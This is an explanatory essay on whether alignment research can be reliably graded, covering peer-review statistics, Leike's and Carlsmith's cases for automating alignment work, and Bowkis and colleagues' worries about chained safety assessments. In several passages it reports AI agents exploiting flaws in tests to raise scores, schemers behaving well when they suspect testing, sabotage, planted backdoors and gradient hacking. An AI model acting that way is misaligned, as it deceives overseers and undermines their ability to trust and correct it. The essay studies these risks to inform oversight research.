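# Can anyone reliably grade alignment research? What studies of peer review suggest

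## What grading research means and why automated alignment research depends on it

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on finding out whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. But by January 2026, the AI model Claude was writing almost all the research code for the alignment team at Anthropic, its developer, according to Anthropic researcher Jan Leike in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Some researchers want to go further and build automated researchers, AI agents that propose, run and write up research with little human help. Their main reason is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work, that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that AI labour may soon speed up the development of even more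 capable AI.

Such a plan needs a way to tell good research from bad. Grading research means judging its quality or correctness, and the grader may be an expert, a panel, a computer program that runs a test, or another AI model. The evidence available to the grader varies a good deal with the kind of research.

Much alignment research consists of experiments. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, which resembles the problem people face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. It measures success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from the correct answers. If it learns from the weak teacher instead and reaches 70%, it has recovered half the gap and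 scores 0.5. Anyone who has the test answers can compute this score.

Other results are theorems. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei analysed a set-up in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. They proved that, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Without the debate, the same judge could check answers only to questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. A mathematician can check the proof line by line, but it does not establish whether real debaters and human judges behave enough like the idealised ones.

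People can assess conceptual alignment research only by thinking and arguing about it. Leike argues, for example, that today's methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, Leike thinks, improving them will be like raising their score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Experiments on models whose work people can still follow do not settle whether that is right. Carlsmith calls work conceptual to the extent that no experiment can test it before somebody has to rely on it. What counts as conceptual therefore changes over time, and some questions that were once purely theoretical have become testable as models have grown more capable.

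### Two uses of a grade

A developer can use grades to train an automated researcher, grading its work and adjusting the model so that highly graded work becomes more likely. Grades can also guide a search without changing the researcher model. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment of this second type, in which Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it, checked the benchmark scores and started again. They tried to maximize the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed.

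A grade can track quality well until a system is optimised to raise it, because optimisation can exploit any gap between the two. Anthropic concedes that even Petri, a simulated audit it used as a further check, is only a proxy for real-world misalignment, meaning a measurable stand-in for the property people care about. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise, the agents sometimes raised it by exploiting flaws in the test in ways none of the authors had predicted.

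The other use of a grade is to decide whether to rely on a result. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme in which people and AI agents study the next generation of agents and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new system is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps study its successor. In most sciences a mistaken paper does limited damage because later work corrects it. Here an overoptimistic assessment could lead the developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

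Bowkis and colleagues point out that once training has pushed agents towards whatever reviewers approve of, the errors that remain in their work will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. A reviewer who decides whether to accept that work is then badly placed to find those errors if they have the same habits as the reviewers in training. Carlsmith adds that people who grade a colleague's work usually know something about how it was produced, for instance that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, so we have to rely more on grading the work itself.

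### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently independent graders give the same work the same grade. Validity is how well grades measure what they should, such as truth or later usefulness. Reliability is much easier to study because it takes only two graders and a set of papers, while studying validity requires an independent way to find out which papers were right.

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In an invented example, two graders read ten papers, pass the same six and fail the same four. Other laboratories then repeat all ten studies, and the findings of three of the passed papers and two of the failed ones hold up. Each grader therefore judged only five of the ten papers correctly, as many as a coin toss would be expected to. They may have agreed because both rewarded confident writing.

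Real graders can fail in a similar way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges that compare two answers and choose the better one. They observe that a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its own verdicts perfectly but be worthless. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly behaved this way. Both scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for consistency when they judged the same pairs again, but the order of the answers swayed both. Every answer appeared in both positions, so an impartial judge would favour each position half the time, and Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from that. People can fail this way too. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026), a review of research on nursing appraisal, describes independent raters in nursing homes whose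 scores matched but clustered at the lenient end, possibly because the raters shared a bias.

Measuring reliability has a complication of its own, because two graders who guess will still agree some of the time. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

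A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) give the example of two obstetricians who each classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had classified recordings at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, for a total of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few recordings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.

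The same raw agreement can come with a far lower kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether comments by human peer reviewers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 comments, with a kappa of 0.12. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 83%, roughly what two people would reach if each marked a random 90% of the comments correct. The 84.7% agreement is therefore little evidence of whether the experts could identify the incorrect comments.

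The low kappa does not show that the experts were careless, because kappa also depends on how much the graded items differ from one another, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain. When nearly all the items deserve the same verdict, a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa close to zero. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance in a different way, was 0.81 for the same comments. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the graders are poor at telling good from bad or that the items varied little, so it helps to see the raw agreement too.

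Kappa can also measure how well a grader agrees with the truth, when the truth is known. In the hypothetical example of the ten papers, kappa is 1 between the two graders and 0 between either grader and the results of the repeated studies.

### Random error and shared bias

Grades can go wrong in two ways, and correcting one does not reduce the other. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) distinguishes bias, a systematic deviation such as favouring certain institutions, from noise, which is variation among judgements that should be the same. Some noise comes from reviewers who are individually quite consistent. One reviewer may be harsher than the rest, and another may value novelty where a colleague values careful method, so a paper's grade depends on which reviewer it gets.

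Averaging scores across a large panel tends to cancel out habits that differ from grader to grader, but not habits that all graders share. Suppose each grader's score is the true quality of the work, plus a bias *b* that all graders share, plus a random error of typical size *s* that is independent from one grader to the next. The average of *n* graders' scores then has a random error of typical size *s*/√*n*. As the panel grows, this error shrinks, but the bias stays at *b*.

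Pass-or-fail verdicts work the same way. If five graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the four extra graders increase confidence in the verdict without making it more accurate.

Studies of agreement can detect random error, which lowers kappa, but not shared bias, which leaves kappa unchanged or even raises it. Shared bias is a particular concern when the graders are AI models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, and that agreement among AI reviewers more likely reflects their common training than accuracy. Measuring how strongly a particular set of models shares its errors requires some work whose correctness is already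 known.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The expected amount of each kind of error depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem about debate, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them.

A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Deciding what a paper's findings imply is one example. But fuzziness alone need not be much of an obstacle to training an AI. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet people do it well, and a developer can train an AI on their answers.

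Bowkis and colleagues call the harder case a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, where human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely noisy. Their main examples come from the overall safety assessment, in which someone has to decide how strongly a set of studies supports the claim that a new system is safe. The studies may all rest on an assumption that nobody has thought to question, so the overall conclusion can be far too reassuring even if each study is individually sound. Asking more experts helps little if they share the assumption. They cite a precedent from nineteenth-century physics, when most physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, until experiment and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to give it up.

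Real projects mix these kinds of task. When researchers search a model for bad behaviour, the result is crisp because the model either misbehaves or does not, but they first have to choose which behaviours to look for and how to build the test. A grader who checks only the final count of misbehaviours does not assess those choices.

### Where the views part

These difficulties can all arise even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because an agent that learns from flawed grades will reproduce the flaws. Carlsmith sets deception aside at first and returns to it later, while Bowkis and colleagues leave sabotage by a scheming agent out of their argument. Deliberate sabotage would make grading even harder, since the agent could choose errors that are hard to find.

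People who accept all of these definitions still reach opposite conclusions about whether automated alignment research can work. They disagree partly about whether graders of research agree with one another at all, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has tested by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Even if graders do agree, their grades may be wrong. People also disagree about how much of alignment anyone can check without relying on judgement. Leike lists several areas in which researchers have made progress measurable, while Wen and colleagues, including Leike, say that most of today's alignment research cannot be graded by its outcome. It is also unclear how accurate a grader has to be, since one that is accurate enough to train an agent may not be nearly accurate enough to decide whether to deploy it.

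## The case that enough alignment research can be graded

Optimists about automated alignment research need people to be able to grade only enough of it to build AI systems that can help with the rest. Jan Leike has defended a strong form of this optimism since 2022, arguing that judging work is generally easier than doing it. Joe Carlsmith's optimism is more qualified. He expects people to grade experiments well and arguments much less well, so he wants to automate the experiments first.

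### A system just good enough to help

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) sets out the plan he favoured while working at OpenAI. He had stopped looking for a once-and-for-all solution to alignment, which might be too hard for people to find. Instead, people could build a "minimal viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of something that is already useful, in this case an automated researcher that helps them make alignment progress faster. The AI would produce most of the work, and people would spend their time evaluating it.

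Leike thinks such a system would be easier to make safe than a general-purpose agent. It can be worse than people at most things, and it needs neither an internet connection nor long-term goals. It doesn't compete with other products, so its developer can use expensive safeguards. It also doesn't have to be fully aligned, because people can discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate. One of his examples is an AI that proves theorems. A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI. But Leike also says that research needs closer scrutiny than other AI output, because its results shape the next generation of AI systems, which gives an untrustworthy AI a way to gain power.

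OpenAI made the idea a formal programme the following year. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

### Why judging might be easier than doing

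The plan saves labour only if people can evaluate research with much less work than it takes to produce it. Leike calls this principle "evaluation is easier than generation" and argues for it mostly by analogy.

His first analogies come from computing. A logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and finding one that makes the formula true may take an enormous search, but a computer can check a proposed assignment in a fraction of a second. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that many of them can't be solved quickly. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more everyday examples. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, and a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

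Leike also finds this pattern in ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never have played in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it. Leike argues that if those judgements were worthless, firms that skipped them would outcompete the others.

Leike's evidence from research itself is the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. They agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, so he concludes that reviews provide a lot of signal for roughly a hundredth of the effort.

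Some of these analogies are much closer to alignment research than others. Football has a scoreboard, and the owner of a phone soon finds out how long the battery lasts, so even an unskilled judge can learn the result. Leike gives nutritional supplements as a case where this feedback is missing. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to know what is in the bottle, and the market is full of products that don't do what their sellers claim. Conference reviewing is the closest analogy, but the 77% agreement isn't corrected for chance. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and he doesn't treat the figure as proof that the committees picked the papers that advance knowledge.

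He also names tasks for which the principle fails. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says the real question is whether the principle holds for the tasks we care about, and he claims that it does for academic research, including alignment research.

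Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. The difficulty would therefore undermine research by people as well as research by AI. But people can draw on what they know about a colleague, as Carlsmith notes, so they might recognise a human solution and still be unable to recognise an AI's.

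### The checker has to know where to look

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the principle fails for alignment research. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to be in the same position, and their ignorance to limit the results more than any shortcoming of the AI does.

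Wentworth gives a deliberately crude example. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. The model only predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet, without judging the plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so the boss trusts the answer. Because everyone involved thinks the check succeeded, they cannot fix the problem by trial and error. Wentworth expects real failures of this kind to be subtler.

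Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends the point to household goods. He says that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw he hadn't thought to check for when he bought it. He has often sat for hours at a desk with the screen at an awkward height, later noticed that his neck hurt, and taken a while to work out why. Buyers don't check for such defects, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He argues that even one property people cannot check is enough to rule out delegating to AI if their survival depends on that property. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" carries over to new situations as ours does.

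Wentworth is also unpersuaded by the analogy with computing. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it doesn't show how common such problems are. Wentworth thinks most real-world problems fall outside it, and gives the example of finding the fridge that best serves his long-term values. One reader replied that this problem is hard for a different reason: nobody can define the right fridge, and no amount of computing power would change that. That seems correct, but Wentworth's objection still holds, because success is just as hard to define in much of alignment research.

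A checker also has to understand more than an author, because an author can stick to familiar techniques but a checker has to deal with whatever a stranger's program contains. Leike gives an example that counts against his own side. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss the flaw when reading the training code. If the code might be malicious, the reviewer can't safely run it either, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

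The best reply begins with the point that delegation can be worthwhile even when checking the work is hard, provided that doing it is harder. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader wrote that hidden defects in a fridge matter to the argument only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them.

The checker can also choose what to accept. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, while Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. But a customer who orders a program that stops doesn't need one, because they can accept only programs that obviously stop. Leike would treat alignment research the same way. If an AI's code depends on some number being prime, and the AI has only a hunch that it is, people should throw the code out. They will lose some good work, but he thinks automated alignment research can do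 without it.

AI can also help with the checking. Once an assistant has pointed out a flaw, the person only has to confirm it. Leike reports that a model trained to write critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they did unaided. He hoped to extend this through recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate a task with the help of AI assistants, use those evaluations to train a model, and then use trained models as assistants on harder tasks. The method works only while evaluation remains easier than generation. Leike expects it to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

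This is a good answer to the claim that delegation is hopeless in general, but Wentworth doesn't quite claim that. He thinks outsourcing most alignment work has a significant chance of succeeding, though he doesn't expect it to. The answer is weaker for flaws that nobody thinks to look for, because a strict grader rejects work that looks doubtful, and the backdoored training code doesn't look doubtful. The case therefore depends heavily on AI assistants finding what people miss. The 50% improvement came from a task that, as Leike says, isn't hard for people, so it is limited evidence about harder tasks.

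### Leike's position in 2026

By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment and relied less on the general principle. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided, and made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. The team isn't sure why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. Leike says that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task.

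Leike thinks researchers can get round the problem by making much of the work measurable. The performance gap recovered serves as a score for scalable oversight, weak-to-strong training and unsupervised elicitation, which is getting a model to use what it knows without labelled answers. Automated auditing tests models about to go into production. One AI places the model in a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave, and another AI judges the transcript. Researchers can score control, the effort to keep even an untrustworthy AI from doing damage, by having AI attackers look for holes. For other work, Leike suggests, they could write a rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it becomes hard to cheat.

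As evidence that measurement helps, Leike cites the progress of Anthropic's own models. They became much more aligned between May and November 2025 according to the audit score, which he calls very imperfect but the best available. One kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero after the team added training data aimed at it. This is evidence that people can improve what they can score, but it is less informative about the harder problem of supervising AI that people no longer understand. For instance, researchers can compute the performance gap recovered only on questions that somebody can already answer, so they have to assume that a method that works on those questions will also work on questions nobody can answer.

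Leike admits that research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, may be hard to evaluate and so hard to automate. He proposes training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things and filtering the findings afterwards, replicating the most interesting ones many times. But filtering findings requires grading them. Replication can show that an effect is real, but an experiment that measures the wrong thing will often replicate too.

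Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of his team's time. But the time they take may not reflect their importance. In 2022 Leike wrote that choosing better problems could greatly increase the value of alignment work even if AI did none of the engineering. He also said that choosing problems was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models that might not be aligned.

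Leike's remaining reason is that the first automated researchers will be roughly as capable as people. He expects alignment researchers to understand what such a system is doing, because it will be working in their own field. Once the system is good enough and trustworthy enough, it can work out how to align superintelligence. For that last step, people have to trust the system itself as well as its papers, and Carlsmith says more about how they might come to do so.

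### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith adopts Leike's milestone and defines it as AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. A physicist can read a string theory textbook written by professors and judge whether it is right, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. Someone who knows no physics can still find out who the professors are and how they worked, which is process-focused evaluation. Most real judgements combine the two, and the less a grader can tell from the work, the more they have to rely on who produced it and how.

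Output-focused evaluation starts with experts reading the research. Scalable oversight can help them evaluate work they couldn't assess alone, for instance by splitting the job into smaller parts that people and AIs can handle. Carlsmith is unsure how much this can help. He doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they divided up the paper and listened to AIs debate it. But alignment experts evaluating the work of an AI at their own level would face a much smaller gap in expertise, and he considers their task substantially easier.

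Process-focused evaluation uses an AI's behaviour on work people can check to predict its behaviour on work they cannot. Researchers might train a model on moderately difficult problems, then test whether it stays honest and careful on harder ones to which they secretly have the answers. They might also look inside the model, or at its written reasoning, for signs of what it is trying to do. Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate one trusted researcher, whom he calls Bob, so closely that it would act like Bob even on questions nobody can check. He thinks it is a very open question whether this would work, partly because there may not be enough of Bob's work to train on.

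This partly answers Wentworth, whose ignorant client looked only at the product. Wentworth expects the client to do no better at choosing an expert, since it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident charlatan. A record on problems with known answers avoids that difficulty, because the client can count the correct answers. But the client can't tell from that count how well the expert would do on other kinds of problems.

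Deception would also undermine the record, because an AI that is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, could behave well whenever it suspects a test. Carlsmith therefore makes detecting and preventing scheming a central part of process-focused evaluation. If developers cannot rule scheming out, they have to rely on checking the work itself, and to a higher standard than usual.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

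How well people can check alignment research depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts intellectual work into three domains according to the questions a grader asks about it.

He calls the easiest kind of research to grade "number go up", because the grader only has to check whether a well-defined score improved. Much research on making AI more capable is like this, since developers can measure how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment research has the same form, such as attempts to lower the rate at which models cheat on tests or flatter their users, and so do Anthropic's trials of automated researchers. Almost anyone can grade such work once someone has done the harder job of choosing a number worth improving.

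Normal science, which includes biology, physics and most experimental alignment research, involves fuzzier questions. A grader asks whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its result and what to try next. Carlsmith still rates the human record of evaluating such work as fairly strong, because these sciences have made clear progress and their experts agree on a great deal. He credits experiments, which keep supplying new evidence, and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields with less of either seem to him harder to grade. Neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and some disputes in theoretical physics persist because the rival theories make no testable predictions.

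Experiments can help researchers interpret alignment test results. A model that scores well may have become better behaved, or may have learned to recognise tests. *Alignment is not solved* describes how Leike's team at Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the effect of this awareness, and found and removed a set of training data that was causing much of it. The final model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, which is hard to explain if awareness alone had produced the good scores. The team still had to judge how much of the problem remained, but it could use experimental evidence as well as argument.

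Carlsmith also points out that companies badly want to automate biology and AI development. He expects them to spend heavily on the same grading problems, which should help alignment research. But he cautions that a bad grade may do less harm in those fields than in alignment, and that AI development could speed up so much that the solutions from other sciences arrive too late.

The third domain is conceptual research. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, he includes descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, overall safety strategies and theories of what an agent is. The boundary depends on how people can evaluate the work much more than on how deep it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

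He ranks the human record here as weak because people who study such questions disagree widely and for a very long time, and they get no result that shows whether they were right. Leike has noticed the same thing in his own field, writing in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress.

Persistent disagreement is good evidence that many of the judges are wrong, since contradictory views cannot all be true, but it doesn't show that nobody can judge well. Part of the contrast with science also comes from how Carlsmith draws the line. When somebody finds a way to test a conceptual question, it becomes normal science and its success counts as science's, which leaves the questions that people have found hardest to settle. The poor record is still the relevant one for a grader who faces those questions today. Carlsmith thinks that human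 thought provides some signal even here, and he found the AI models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also notes a possible advantage for automation, since feedback on an argument doesn't have to wait for a laboratory.

### Automating the experiments first

Carlsmith's plan follows from this ranking. Developers should first automate empirical alignment research, which people can grade about as well as they grade other sciences. They should then use large amounts of it to improve the methods for grading conceptual research.

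Automated researchers would run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, including versions that no person has thought of. They would study how a model's behaviour carries over from one type of task to another, and how to detect scheming. They would also work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Carlsmith has high hopes for interpretability because researchers can read and alter every part of an artificial network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about people's ability to evaluate alignment research, makes an exception for interpretability because he thinks people can see and verify the results.

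It is hard to measure how well people grade arguments when nobody knows which arguments are right. Leike describes a method that might transfer, in which researchers deliberately make a piece of work better or worse and see whether evaluators can tell the versions apart with and without AI help. They could, for example, plant errors in an essay on AI strategy. This would measure how often evaluators miss errors that somebody knew how to plant, but the worrying errors are those that nobody has recognised as errors. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy. Researchers may have to study oversight in fields where answers can be checked and hope that the lessons apply elsewhere.

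The experiments could also show that even the best scalable oversight doesn't go very far, a possibility Carlsmith considers. Developers would then have to rely on process-focused evidence, trusting an AI's conceptual work because of what they had learned about the AI. That is a reasonable fallback if the AI isn't scheming. If it might be, he is more hopeful about getting usable experimental work from it than conceptual work, since experiments and proofs leave less room for sabotage. But he also notes that physics and biology don't show that science can withstand saboteurs, because those fields have seldom had to.

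### How much conceptual work has to come first

The plan would be circular if building the first expert-level automated researcher required a great deal of new conceptual work, because people would need AI help with that work from the very system they were trying to build. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that this won't happen. He expects reaching safe superintelligence to require substantial conceptual research, but thinks building the first automated researcher mainly requires much more of the experimental work that people already do.

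Before relying on an automated researcher, a developer needs an overall safety assessment, and Carlsmith agrees that producing one is at least partly a conceptual task. He compares it to the safety cases that engineers write for nuclear plants and aircraft, which also go beyond any single test but aren't regarded as philosophy. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a language model may behave differently when it is being inspected, unlike a reactor valve. Engineers can also draw on long experience of how valves fail, and there is no such experience yet with expert-level automated researchers.

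Carlsmith's best reason for optimism is that people do not have to trust the first system very far. They can keep reviewing its work and restrict what it can do, so their safety need not depend on its good intentions and they have less to establish in advance. Review and restrictions offer less protection against a research mistake that looks correct, which can do harm after people have approved the work.

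If the assumption is wrong, the first automated researcher depends on conceptual advances that no experiment can test beforehand. If only a few are missing, people may be able to supply them without AI help. If many are missing, a developer could accept conceptual work from weaker AI systems and grade it by reading and arguing, the method with the poor record. Or it could wait for human researchers, which requires AI companies to hold back development for as long as the work takes. Carlsmith favours holding back where possible but thinks it unwise to count on a long global pause. He also mentions the more speculative option of using AI to develop emulations of human brains that would do the research faster.

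Even then, automating the experiments could produce better methods of containing AI systems and better evidence of how dangerous they are. Carlsmith thinks such evidence could persuade people to slow down. But automation would not relieve the shortage of people able to judge conceptual work. He describes the field as young, with few experts and few examples of good work.

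## The case that the decisive judgements cannot be graded

Carlsmith accepts that an overall safety assessment is partly a conceptual task, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can manage it for the first automated researchers. Bowkis and colleagues, in a May 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, think the assessment is where the plan is most likely to go wrong. They don't deny that people can grade many experiments, but they worry that the conclusion a developer finally acts on could be badly mistaken even if agents run good experiments and reviewers check them carefully.

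### A chain of assessments

In their model, Agent 0 and its human colleagues estimate how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. Agent 1 later helps assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each agent is only slightly less capable than its successor, so that it can do the research its successor requires.

The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a developer estimated a 1% chance of scheming for each of many agents, about one in a hundred should turn out to be schemers. But nobody can check calibration that way, because there will be few agents and a single mistake could be catastrophic.

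Bowkis and colleagues study the case in which everyone finds the research convincing but it contains a serious error. They set aside sabotage, and they also set aside cases where the research finds no way to align the next agent, because the developer would then at least know about the failure.

In the early stages, people would still make the hardest judgements. They would choose the targets and put the assessment together, perhaps partly by surveying research staff, while agents ran the experiments. Later, agents would invent their own metrics and write the assessments themselves, using concepts increasingly unfamiliar to people. The human researchers would then resemble a funding body that judges the results of a grant. A flaw in an agent's metric would carry over into every later study that tried to improve the score.

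### What a proxy shows and how evidence adds up

Two judgements in the assessment are especially hard to check. One is deciding what a test result implies about the property that matters. A developer can't test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers study proxies. They run honesty tests, look for signs of deception inside the model, and build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a bad trait for study.

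Suppose a detector catches 99% of the lies told by a model organism that researchers trained to lie. Anyone with the data can check that figure, but they can't tell from it whether the detector would catch a far more capable model that had learned to deceive in some other way. To predict that, somebody has to judge how similar the two cases are.

Anthropic's own trials leave this judgement to people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures, in which the agents' best methods substantially reduced the failures that the benchmarks measured. That is good evidence that agents can improve a proxy, but it doesn't show how closely the proxy tracks alignment. Anthropic's earlier report on weak-to-strong research concludes that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas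 to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Optimists and pessimists therefore agree to a surprising extent about what the hard part is.

The other judgement is how to combine many pieces of evidence. Ten studies are unlikely to all be wrong if their possible errors are unrelated, but the errors are often related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong too, so the risk is much higher than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

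Such links can arise when agents share weights and training data, reviewers share blind spots, or papers share methods. A shared interpretability technique is easy to notice, but other links are hidden, and a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Links can also appear suddenly. Many papers might assume that models can't do gradient hacking, which means manipulating their own training to control what they learn. If a new agent learned to do it, all of those papers would become unreliable at once.

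A developer could try to avoid the problem by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers. The assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of importance, which is also hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues point to a technique from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network, which maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. It should help, but only with the dependencies that someone has thought to include.

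### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues admit that people make both judgements badly too, but they give five reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find.

Optimisation pressure is the most familiar of them. Training an agent to win reviewers' approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, compared this to the board game Go in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A program trained for long enough against one opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to strong players. In the same way, an agent trained against a fixed set of reviewers could become very good at convincing them and bad at research. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, but training adjusts the agent directly after every verdict.

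Agents may also make mistakes that people would rarely make and so don't look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could learn the test's purpose from the name. This is easy to fix, but only if the reviewer thinks to check the file name. Other leaks could be much subtler, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues that a human reviewer wouldn't notice.

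AI research is also likely to be more correlated, because agents trained with the same reward model, which scores their work during training, inherit its biases. Replying to Leike in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Jacob Pfau argues that people can trust science mainly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and less because individual scientists have good judgement. That protection disappears if one model or a few closely related models do all the work. Pfau also doubts that reviewers could find the judgement calls and check only those. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so its judgement affects every part of the work.

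The volume of research makes these links harder to trace. Fifty papers contain 1,225 pairs that might share a flaw, and 5,000 papers contain about 12.5 million. Reviewers would also have less time for each paper. Bowkis and colleagues expect hurried reviewers to miss more, citing a 2012 review of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

Finally, a method of aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate at all. An agent that had studied millions of training runs might recognise that a new one would go wrong but be unable to give a reason that any person could follow. People would have to accept or reject its advice without being able to check its reasoning for mistakes.

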